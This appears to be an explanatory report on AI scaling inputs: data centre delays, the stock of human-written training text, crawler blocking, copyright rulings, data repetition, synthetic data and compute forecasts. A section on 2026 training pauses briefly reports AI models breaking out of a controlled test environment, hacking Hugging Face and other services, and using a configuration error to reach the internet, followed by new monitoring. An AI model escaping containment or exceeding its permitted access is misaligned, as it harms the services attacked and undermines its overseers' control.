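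Delays matter less to the total capacity opened each year than to the customers waiting for it, because most late projects open the following year. If developers plan 10 GW for one year and 15 GW for the next, and 26% of each slips by a year, then in the second year 3.9 GW is delayed but 2.6 GW delayed from the first year opens. The second year's total is 13.7 GW, only 9% below the plan. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that nearly 6 GW opened in 2025 despite the delays, a record that Sightline expected 2026 to beat.

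Individual sites are harder to predict, even for people who study their permits. In 2026, three sources gave different dates for OpenAI's planned campus in New Mexico. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027. In November, Epoch AI projected completion in 2028. Knuhtsen and colleagues expected the site to have no power until 2029, because the state had refused to let a gas pipeline cross its land and federal regulators had opened a full review of the route.

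An optimistic AI forecast published in December 2026 can add little to the capacity that opens in 2027. A new site on open land that took as long as Abilene would get its first chips running in spring 2028. Two or three more projects as quick as the first stage of Colossus 2 could add 0.5 to 0.7 GW within eight months, or roughly 4% to 10% of the totals estimated above. A pessimistic forecast could remove more capacity, since companies can leave finished halls empty or stop work on half-built ones. OpenAI has already pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene, as Epoch AI notes, though the original eight buildings went ahead.

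## The stock of human-written text for training

The amount of text that people have already written is fixed, whereas companies can build more chip factories, power plants and data centres given enough time. Language models get most of their knowledge from *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. Developers measure this text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In English, 100 tokens make about 80 words.

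Hiring people to write more text would be possible but very expensive. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year. Their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars, and few of them could keep up that pace and still write well.

The stock therefore grows slowly whatever anyone forecasts. A forecast can still change how much of the text developers may use, how often they reuse it and how much they need.

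### From web pages to usable tokens

Villalobos and his co-authors, most of them at Epoch AI, revised their estimate of the stock in June 2024. They multiplied the number of pages in Google's index by the average amount of plain text on a page, which they took from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

| Step | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion | 100 billion to 1.2 trillion |
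| Plain text per page | 7,000 bytes | 6,100 to 8,200 bytes |
| Plain text per token | 4 bytes | 2 to 5 bytes |
| Raw stock | 510 trillion tokens | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Share good enough for training | | 10% to 40% |
| Gain from training on the same text repeatedly | | 3 to 5 times |
| Effective stock | about 300 trillion tokens | 100 to 1,000 trillion |

The central figures in the first three rows multiply to about 440 trillion tokens. The team's result is higher because they simulated the uncertainty in each figure, and the number of pages could be far above 250 billion.

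The quality adjustment removes most of the raw stock. In one experiment Epoch AI relied on, the best models were trained on about a tenth of the original web text. The repetition adjustment then adds much of the stock back. Keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens for quality and multiplying by four for repetition gives about 400 trillion, close to the 300 trillion in Epoch AI's summary.

Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the stock grows by 0% to 10% a year. They had conflicting evidence about its growth. People keep publishing new pages, but old pages disappear, and Google's index seems to have stayed the same size for a decade. The number of internet users rises by only 2% to 4% a year.

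Social media and private messages hold much more text. Including them would bring the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but would delay full use of the stock by only about a year and a half. Several competing companies control this text, and training on private messages would seriously violate users' privacy.

The team averaged two projections to forecast demand. One extended the past growth of training sets, about 2.4-fold a year. The other was based on expected computing power and on the assumption that developers use 20 tokens for each *parameter*, one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The median forecast was that one training run would use the whole effective stock in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

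Developers often train smaller models on more text because smaller models are cheaper to run. If they used five times as many tokens per parameter as the 20 assumed, the date would move to 2027, and if they used a hundred times as many, it would have been 2025.

### How long a stock lasts

Suppose 300 trillion usable tokens exist, and the largest training set has 30 trillion and doubles every year. The training set must grow tenfold to match the stock, which takes a little over three years.

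| Change to the example | Years until the training set matches the stock |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3 |
| The stock grows by 5% a year | 3.6 |
| Developers lose access to a quarter of the text | 2.9 |
| Developers lose access to half of the text | 2.3 |
| Developers use the text four times, and each pass is as useful as the first | 5.3 |
| Training sets grow 2.4-fold a year | 2.6 |
| Training sets grow by 50% a year | 5.7 |

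Because demand doubles every year, an error in the estimated size of the stock changes the date it runs out only modestly. Moving from the low end of the interval, 100 trillion tokens, to the high end, 1,000 trillion, delays that date by only 3.3 years. Slower growth in training sets can delay it more than a large discovery of new text.

Epoch AI's forecast already includes repetition in its stock of 300 trillion tokens, so the two years gained from four passes can't be added to it. Without repetition, the usable stock is nearer 100 trillion tokens. A training set of 30 trillion tokens that doubles every year would use up this stock in 1.7 years, or in 3.7 years if four passes over the data were all fully useful.

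### The exhaustion forecast so far

The first version of the forecast, from 2022, estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use it up by 2024. It was roughly right about demand, since Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI's 2022 estimate of the stock was too low. Epoch AI had assumed that about half of the high-quality text came from books, scientific papers and similar collections, which are limited. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could produce better models than these collections, and Epoch AI raised its estimate fivefold. It raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five after experiments showed that models could train on the same text several times with little loss in performance.

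Those experiments were partly a response to the forecast. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cited the prediction that text would run out in 2024 as a reason to study what developers should do when it does. Its results, published in May 2023, helped move the predicted date to 2028. The forecast was therefore slightly self-defeating within a year, although no one had written more text because of it. The researchers might have studied repetition anyway, since they also expected text to run short in languages other than English.

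The 2024 forecast reached a much larger audience. Fortune (2024) covered it the day it came out and warned of a bottleneck for OpenAI. For the first year, training sets grew as predicted. In Epoch AI's table of models, the largest openly reported training set grew by a factor of 2.4, from 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024 to 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025.

Reported sizes then stopped growing. If they had kept growing at the same rate, the largest training set would have had about 86 trillion tokens by April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports more than 32 trillion, *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) 20.7 trillion, *Motif 3* (2026) about 12.5 trillion and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) about 8.2 trillion. These totals also overstate how much human writing the developers used. A.X K2's total, for example, includes synthetic text.

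This is weak evidence about the largest models, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their training sets. Epoch AI's table gives 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day. The table doesn't explain the difference, so the larger number is a poor basis for a trend.

Epoch AI gives a long-run growth rate of 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, the largest training set would have grown from 36 trillion to 300 trillion tokens by the end of 2026. No openly reported training set is close to that size, though the median date of 2028 may still prove right.

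### Websites that block AI crawlers

Access to text can shrink within months. Many website owners use a file called robots.txt to ask *crawlers*, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away from some or all of their site. In August 2023 OpenAI announced that its crawler, GPTBot, would follow these requests, and many owners soon asked it to stay away.

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, measured how much training text this affected. They examined about 14,000 websites whose pages appear in three public training collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Nearly 4,000 of the sites were the largest sources, and 10,000 were a random sample. For each site, they retrieved monthly copies of robots.txt and the terms of service, dating from January 2016 to April 2024.

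| Tokens from sites that fully block at least one AI-related crawler | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole collections | about 1% | 5–7% |
| Largest sources | under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest sources | 3% | nearly 45% |

The figures overstate what any one company lost, because a site counted as restricted if it blocked any of several crawlers. Among C4's largest sources, sites with 25.9% of the tokens blocked OpenAI, but sites with only 4.1% of the tokens blocked Meta. Terms of service restricted much more, about 45% of C4, but most crawlers ignore them.

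In the example above, losing 5% to 7% of the text would bring full use forward by about a month. The loss is more serious for particular kinds of text, especially news. Longpre and colleagues expected a further 2% to 4% of all tokens to become restricted by April 2025. Later studies mostly count websites rather than tokens, so they can't confirm the forecast directly, but they show that blocking has become common on large sites.

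Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the million most visited websites in September 2025. Of these, 10.6% barred GPTBot, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. Among news outlets that a rating service considered highly factual, 55% barred it, compared with under 4% of those rated low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found a similar gap in May 2025, when 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

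The average quality of web text does not seem to have fallen so far. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored samples from FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl, and found that the share of text with high educational value rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. But over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 in FineWeb's educational subset came from sites that later barred Common Crawl's crawler.

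Infrastructure companies can change AI crawlers' access to websites faster than individual site owners can. Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). Site owners wanted this, perhaps because AI crawlers sent them few visitors. In Cloudflare's data, Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, while OpenAI's fetched 1,700.

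Owners objected mainly to losing visitors and to companies using their work without payment. Probably few were reacting to forecasts that text would run out. But a forecast of scarcity gives them another reason to withhold their text, because it implies that their archives will become more valuable.

Blocking doesn't remove copies that developers already have, so whether the usable stock shrinks depends on how developers treat old text. *Apertus* (2025), an open model from Switzerland, applied each site's restrictions as of January 2025 to its whole collection, deleting blocked content as far back as 2013. Other developers usually apply restrictions only from the date of collection, if at all.

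Respecting the restrictions has had little effect on model performance in small tests. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models trained with and without blocked text and found no significant difference overall. The researchers could afford to train only small models, and they warn that the gap may widen as more sites opt out.

### Licences and court rulings

Some publishers sell access. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde, among others, admitted OpenAI's crawlers while explicitly barring other crawlers, which they attribute to licensing agreements. As with wafers and turbines, a buyer can pay to redirect a fixed supply towards itself. But a publisher can sell the same article to every AI company, which a manufacturer can't do with a turbine.

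Small sites find it harder to sell their text. *terms.txt* (2026) proposes a replacement for robots.txt because robots.txt can't state a price or confirm that a crawler belongs to the company it names. A site that would accept a modest payment may therefore block all crawlers.

Courts can also change the usable stock immediately. In June 2025 two federal judges in California issued rulings, neither binding on other courts, on whether AI companies may train on copyrighted books without permission. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, largely because the writers suing the company had offered too little evidence that the training harmed the market for their books.

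Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 titles. If the books average 100,000 words, they contain about 60 billion tokens, or 0.2% of a 30-trillion-token training set. At that price per token, the whole training set would cost over $700 billion. Developers could not pay that rate for most of the web, although a damages settlement is not a market price for a licence.

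### Getting more from the same text

A model doesn't learn everything from a text the first time, so developers can train on it again. Each pass through the training text is an *epoch*. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to measure how much extra epochs help. They held computing power fixed and replaced fresh text with repeated text.

Their largest model made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its prediction error on unseen text was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model after one pass over 178 billion. They summarised the results in a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

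*D*′ = *U* + *U* × *R*\* × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*))

Here *U* is the number of different tokens, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *R*\* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, and 16 passes are worth 10.5 times. Each further pass adds less, and the total can't exceed 16 times the original.

A more recent study, *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026), gives lower estimates for four passes. Chai and Xiong trained a separate model on fresh text for each comparison instead of relying on a fitted formula, and found that a second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. In tests with one billion different tokens, the repeated text in a four-pass run was worth 81% as much as fresh text for a small model but only 59% for one with a billion parameters. The 2023 formula gives 91%. With the lower values from the tests,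 four passes would add 1.5 to 1.8 years in the example above, instead of two.

They also found that the harm from repetition depends mainly on one quantity:

*z* = (*R* − 1) × *N*/*U*

In their notation, *R* is the total number of passes, *N* is the number of parameters and *U* is the number of different tokens. The extra error, compared with training on the same amount of fresh text, is roughly proportional to *z*. If a developer doubles the size of a model without adding text, the extra error from repetition roughly doubles. With the text held fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. More passes than that made the model worse, which the 2023 formula can't represent.

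Repetition may therefore become less useful when developers need it most. This remains uncertain for the largest models, which have hundreds of times as many parameters as any in these experiments. Chai and Xiong also found that repeated text stays useful for more passes when models are trained on more tokens per parameter. It lost half its value after four or five passes at up to 20 tokens per parameter, but only after about ten passes at 300.

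Developers can also relax their filters. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that filtering matters less as computing power grows, because a model with enough training can learn from poor text without much harm. Using all the raw web text instead of a fifth of it would increase the stock fivefold and add 2.3 years in the example. But the study covers only one type of model, and its authors still expect filtering to help when computing power is scarce.

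Computer code is another supplement. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into the training text could double the number of useful tokens, even when models were tested only on ordinary language.

### Synthetic text and checkable tasks

By early 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. That is more than any training set listed above except that of gpt-oss-120b, for which Epoch AI's figure is doubtful. But a model's output may contain little that the next model could not have learned from the original human text.

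Careless training on model-written text can also do damage. A model produces common phrases and ideas more reliably than rare ones, so rare material becomes scarcer in its output. A second model trained on that output has less rare material to learn from and produces even less. Over several generations the text becomes uniform and unrealistic, which researchers call *model collapse*. *Future of AI Models* (2025) measured growing similarity among online texts and treated it as an early sign of the problem. But this similarity doesn't prove that models are getting worse, and human writers may be changing their style too.

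Researchers reply that collapse is most severe when synthetic text replaces human text. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing the two reduced the damage. Developers can also keep synthetic text close to a human source. *RePro* (2025) trains a model to rewrite existing web text faithfully, and *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trains text generators for the same purpose. Both cite the expected shortage of human text as a reason for the work, so the forecast that human text will run out is still encouraging research that could make it wrong.

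Companies now add synthetic text that they control to their training data and filter out synthetic text they find on the web. SK Telecom used stronger models to generate new training text for A.X K2. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes removing the output of weaker models and poor machine translations from its training text. Such filtering will become harder as AI writing improves, which makes web text from before 2023 more valuable.

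Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answers. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a problem many times and training favours the attempts that succeed. A program can test whether code runs or a proof is valid, so people don't need to write the solutions. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned from millions of machine-generated geometry problems.

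Essays and business plans are much harder to check automatically than mathematics or code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks has begun to play a major role in training language models, but says it is unclear how far generated data can replace human text in pretraining. Success in mathematics and programming therefore doesn't show that developers can do without new human writing on other subjects.

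Developers can also make models larger without adding any text. Epoch AI estimates that with 300 trillion tokens, enlarging models could bring gains equivalent to up to about 100 times more computing power before progress levelled off. Running out of new text would therefore slow improvement gradually rather than stop it in a particular year.

Most of these substitutes use more computing power, so a shortage of human text can increase demand for chips and electricity. Generating a token takes roughly a third as much computation as training on it, if the model generating the text and the model being trained are the same size. If developers keep only one generated text in ten, each token they keep takes more than three times as much computation to generate as to train on. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), which compares repeated text with paraphrases, leaves the computation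 used to generate text out of its measure of training compute.

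## Forecasts of total compute and of AI capability

Many people read forecasts of AI capability and of how much computing power the world or a single company will have, but few read forecasts of wafer output or electrical transformer deliveries. Because chips and electricity are scarce, a new forecast can do little to change total computing power for a year or two. Scarcity limits a forecast's effect on capability less, since a company can put its chips to a different use within days and better software gets more out of each chip.

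### Why Epoch AI expected a slowdown

Second and Ho (2025) argue in their Epoch AI article *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that the growth of AI companies' computing power will soon slow because each larger step takes longer to build. A company with a small budget can rent chips immediately, while one that wants to spend hundreds of billions of dollars needs chip factories that nobody has built yet.

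| What the company has to do | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
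| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Second and Ho summarise the table with the rule that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. This fits the table as a whole, since $30 million to $300 billion is four tenfold steps and the lead time rises by four to five years. But the first two steps, up to $3 billion, add about a year and a half, while the next two add about three years. The rule may therefore underestimate the added lead time for a company that already owns billions of dollars' worth of chips.

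Longer lead times slow growth, in their account, because investors don't want to commit everything at once. They would rather pay for one expansion, see what the resulting products earn and then decide on the next. If an expansion takes longer to build, investors learn about its returns later and so make the next decision later.

### From 2030 to 2035

Second and Ho estimate that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would pass $1 trillion after 5.3 years, in late 2030. With longer lead times, they forecast that it would reach that level around 2035.

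Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold steps. If each step adds a year, the last order takes 1.8 years longer to arrive than the first. OpenAI would then reach $1 trillion in 2032 if it kept placing orders on the old schedule, so the extra year per step doesn't produce a five-year delay by itself.

Reaching 2035 requires the delays to accumulate, which happens if each round of investment waits for the previous one to finish. Second and Ho write that the delays accumulate, but they don't specify the size of a round. Tripling the compute in each round gives a date close to theirs. At 2.2-fold growth a year, tripling takes 1.4 years. Each round also takes about half a year longer than the one before, because a tenfold increase in compute adds about a year and tripling is about half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale.

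| Round | Compute at the end | Time at the old pace | Added delay | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $45 billion | 1.4 years | 0.5 years | 2027 |
| 2 | $135 billion | 1.4 years | 1.0 years | 2029 |
| 3 | $405 billion | 1.4 years | 1.4 years | 2032 |
| 4 | $1 trillion | 1.1 years | 1.8 years | 2035 |

The date depends heavily on the size of the rounds. With tenfold rounds, which Second and Ho use to illustrate cautious investment, OpenAI would reach that level in 2033. If it doubled its compute each round, it would reach only $960 billion by 2037.

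The date depends even more on whether investors wait for the results of one round before funding the next. A company can order its next data centre before the last one opens, and if it orders early enough to allow for the longer lead time, it need not fall behind. In 2026 TSMC's customers were asking for more wafers while many of the data centres for their earlier orders were still under construction, so they seem to have been overlapping their rounds of investment rather than waiting for results.

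Second and Ho list several reasons why the slowdown might be smaller. With better benchmarks, investors could estimate what a model will earn before anyone deploys it. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and a government that wants faster construction could pay for it. They also say that lead times might grow by only four months per tenfold step instead of eight, which is odd because the rest of the article uses a full year. With tripling rounds, a four-month increase would put the trillion-dollar date in 2032, and an eight-month increase would put it in late 2033. They are confident that there will be a slowdown but much less sure how large it will be.

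Their table also fits a company that has to build everything itself better than one that can take over what others have built. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Colossus 1 has about 300,000 *H100-equivalents*, meaning that it can calculate as fast as that many Nvidia H100 chips. By renting, Anthropic avoided the one to two years it usually takes to build a site of that size.

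Other companies still have plenty of compute that Anthropic and OpenAI could take over. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies used a combined 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than chip factories can expand the world's supply.

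*Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar conclusion based on spending rather than construction time. The computing power of the largest training systems has been growing about 3.55-fold a year, partly because companies spend more each year. If spending levelled off, growth would come only from cheaper computation and would slow to about 1.4-fold a year.

So far there is little sign of either slowdown. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI finds no statistically significant slowing within that period. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year.

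This counts only slightly against Second and Ho, because most of the capacity that opened in 2026 came from decisions made before their article appeared. In the example with tripling rounds, the first round finishes just half a year late. The years from 2027 to 2029 will be a much better test. Money may become the tighter limit before then. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. To keep growing, such companies need money from lenders or shareholders, who may be quicker to change their minds.

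### Which quantities react first

The table ranks the quantities that AI forecasts predict, starting with the quickest to react. The times are rough.

| Quantity | Reaction to an optimistic forecast | Reaction to a pessimistic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rental prices | days to weeks | days to weeks |
| Revenue | weeks to months | weeks to months |
| Largest training run | months | days, if the company stops it |
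| Capability of released models | months | days, if the company holds a model back |
| Algorithmic efficiency | months to years | months to years |
| Installed compute | one to three years | months to years, unless owners switch chips off |

Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026, according to Epoch AI, which considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Nvidia's Hopper chips became more expensive to rent at short notice even though, as Chiam and colleagues point out, they were almost two generations old. Chiam and colleagues asked every specialist AI cloud company they knew for a small cluster and found that other customers had already taken everything. If renters cut their use by 0.5% for each 1% rise in price, then at the old price they would have wanted about 14% more than was available. But prices for short rentals exaggerate the change in what large AI companies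 pay, since these companies mostly have long contracts.

Revenue can also grow much faster than the stock of hardware. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, while the world's stock of AI compute was tripling every year, or growing about 32% a quarter. Most of Anthropic's growth must therefore have come from earning more per chip or taking a larger share of the chips. Even so, Chiam and colleagues believe that with more compute, Anthropic would have added more than the $6 billion of annualised revenue it gained in February.

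A company's largest training run can grow faster than its stock of chips because the company can devote a larger share of the chips to that run. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but companies have disclosed little about their runs since early 2025.

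A company can keep growing this way only until its largest run uses all of its chips. Suppose the run uses a fifth of them now and the company wants it to grow fivefold every year. If the company's stock of chips grows 2.2-fold a year, the run's share has to rise 2.3-fold a year and will reach 100% in about two years. Second and Ho likewise expected that companies could keep up fivefold growth for only one or two more years. If the stock quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did up to 2025, the share will take about seven years to reach 100%.

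Installed compute is the slowest to respond to a forecast, though it responds faster when chip output is growing quickly. A forecast might, for example, raise chip output by 5% in each of the first two years, 12% in the third and 25% in the fourth. If output would otherwise have stayed level, total production over the four years rises by just under 12%. But if output would have grown 2.5-fold a year anyway, chips from the latest year make up about 60% of the total, and installed compute ends the fourth year about 19% higher. The forecast still has little effect in the first year, when a 5% increase in output raises installed compute by only 3%.

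### Getting more from the same chips

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability developers get from a given amount of computation. They can raise it without new factories, through better training methods and smaller models that perform as well as larger ones. Forecasters disagree about how fast it grows even more than they disagree about chip supply.

The price of a fixed level of performance gives some idea of the range. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model that reaches a given milestone has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. Chips have become only about 30% more cost-effective a year, and adjusting for this leaves a fall of between 7-fold and 700-fold. Part of the remaining fall comes from suppliers accepting lower profits or keeping their chips busier, so it overstates the improvement in algorithms. It also reflects the cost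 of repeating an old achievement, which may be much easier than reaching a new one.

Faster gains in algorithmic efficiency shorten the delay caused by a hardware shortage. Suppose a company expected to quadruple its chips in a year but gets half as many as planned. With no gains in efficiency, it is six months behind. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, its effective computing power grows 12-fold a year on the original plan, and the shortfall puts it about three months behind. If they become 30 times as efficient every year, the delay is less than two months.

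A shortage of chips could also slow the gains themselves, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Second and Ho expect companies with less compute to run fewer or smaller experiments and find fewer improvements. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that if AI systems do the research, there is a good chance that limited compute would not stop progress from accelerating, though it describes itself as a rough note with uncertain conclusions. Neither side can settle the question with past data, because the numbers of researchers and chips have grown together.

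Forecasts also depend on how hardware is measured. Most count arithmetic operations per second, but an AI agent working through a long task also depends on how fast its chips can read memory and exchange data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, with these speeds included, the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A forecaster could therefore have predicted arithmetic capacity correctly and still underestimated the number of agents that companies could run.

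### The training pauses of 2026

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It then reviewed the halted jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

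OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and work on customers' products continued. Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer.

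OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company saying this pause lasted 11 days.

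None of these decisions removed chips from data centres. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, so its chips stay available to it for years. It could use some of the chips freed by a pause to serve customers or run permitted research. Someone forecasting installed compute for 2026 could ignore both pauses, though they mattered a great deal for forecasting the date of OpenAI's next model. The two pauses with known lengths total 25 days, or 7% of a year, and some work stopped for longer.

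The new safeguards will also take up chips after training resumes. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring systems add about 20% to the computation needed for the work they monitor, so the same chips can do about 17% less of that work. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, about two and a half months of growth would make up the difference.

OpenAI's August slowdown was partly a response to preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in the company's safety rules. This capability forecast was self-defeating and had almost no lead time, although it only delayed the outcome and OpenAI had more information than any outside forecaster.

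### Would slower AI companies hurt chipmakers?

Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, thought chipmakers would "feel it quickly" if the biggest buyers started to pace their spending. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) quoted him when TSMC announced a 68.7% rise in profit for the quarter that included OpenAI's August pause. The record profit is consistent with his view, because companies paused training without cancelling chip orders, which take months to fill. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships.

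Demand for TSMC's leading-edge wafers exceeds supply, and on investors' assumptions it could fall by 23% to 33% before any production line stood idle. OpenAI and Anthropic account for a larger share of new chips than of existing ones because they are growing faster than everyone else. If two companies together start with 15% to 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it in a year while the world total triples, they take 23% to 30% of the compute chipmakers add that year.

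If the two companies halved their purchases, demand for AI chips would fall by 11% to 15%, and other customers would probably take the wafers. If both stopped buying, the fall would use up most or all of the margin by which demand exceeds supply. Phone makers also buy these wafers, so the effect on total demand for them at TSMC would be somewhat smaller. But some of the orders may be inflated. If real demand exceeds supply by only 15% to 25%, it can fall by no more than 13% to 20% before production drops, and halving the two companies' purchases would use up most of that margin.

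A slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic would probably also spread to other companies. Epoch AI notes that capital spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the expansion. If OpenAI and Anthropic signed fewer contracts, these cloud companies would have less reason to build, and their lenders would have less reason to finance the construction.

How long TSMC is protected also depends on growth. If demand stopped rising at the end of 2026 and TSMC's leading-edge capacity kept growing by about 25% a year, supply would catch up after 1.2 to 1.8 years, in 2028. It might catch up sooner because several fabs that TSMC approved in 2026 start production around then. Supply could therefore catch up if laboratories held their spending level for two years, but not if they only slowed down for a few weeks.

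Broadcom, which designs AI chips for Google and others, forecasts revenue from these chips of $58 billion in its 2026 financial year, $115 billion in 2027 and $230 billion in 2028, according to TrendForce's *Broadcom Targets $115B AI Revenue in FY27, Nearly 2X FY26* (2026). Broadcom bases its outlook partly on what AI companies tell it, so the forecast is of limited use as a check on those companies' plans. Its executives see supply as the main obstacle, and one told analysts that TSMC's production limits had become a bottleneck (CNAS, 2026).

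### What AI 2027 assumed about supply

AI 2027 is a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems overtake human researchers during 2027. Its hardware assumptions come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year.

Dean based this rate on two estimates: each year, chips would calculate 1.35 times as fast for the same area of silicon, and factories would produce 1.65 times as much area. He assumed that packaging and high-bandwidth memory would limit production. Both industries planned to grow about 1.6-fold a year. Dean expected them to exceed their plans and double output each year, but lowered the figure because newer chips are harder to make.

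He also judged it "very unlikely" that wafer supply would limit AI chip production over the next three years. AI used at most 3% of TSMC's combined 5- and 3-nanometre output in 2023, and he expected its share to stay below about 40% by 2027 even if AI's use doubled every year.

The share grew almost exactly as this implies. Doubling 3% twice gives 12%, and Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used 12% in 2025. Yet wafers were scarce by March 2026, less than a year after Dean's forecast. Dean combined two generations of chips, so he missed the danger that nearly all AI companies would move to the newer one at the same time. Phone and PC makers were also still using the production lines, so AI companies ran short long before they needed all the wafers.

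His forecast of the total was much more accurate. He expected 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes three months. For the end of 2026 he forecast 40 million. If the 20 million grows two- to threefold, as Epoch AI assumes, the total would be between 40 and 60 million, so the wafer shortage seems to have limited the total without pushing it below his forecast.

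Dean forecast that the leading AI company's compute would grow much faster, increasing 40-fold between the end of 2024 and the end of 2027. The world's compute would grow tenfold, and the company's share of it would grow fourfold, from about 5% to 20%. Growth in the world's compute depends on factories, many of which companies had already committed to building. The company's share depends on money and contracts, so a forecast can affect it much sooner. A popular scenario that persuaded investors to back OpenAI could help to fulfil the forecast of OpenAI's share without increasing the world's total compute.

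Revenue has grown faster than the scenario assumed. Dean expected the leading company to reach $50 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. Anthropic was reportedly approaching $45 billion in May.

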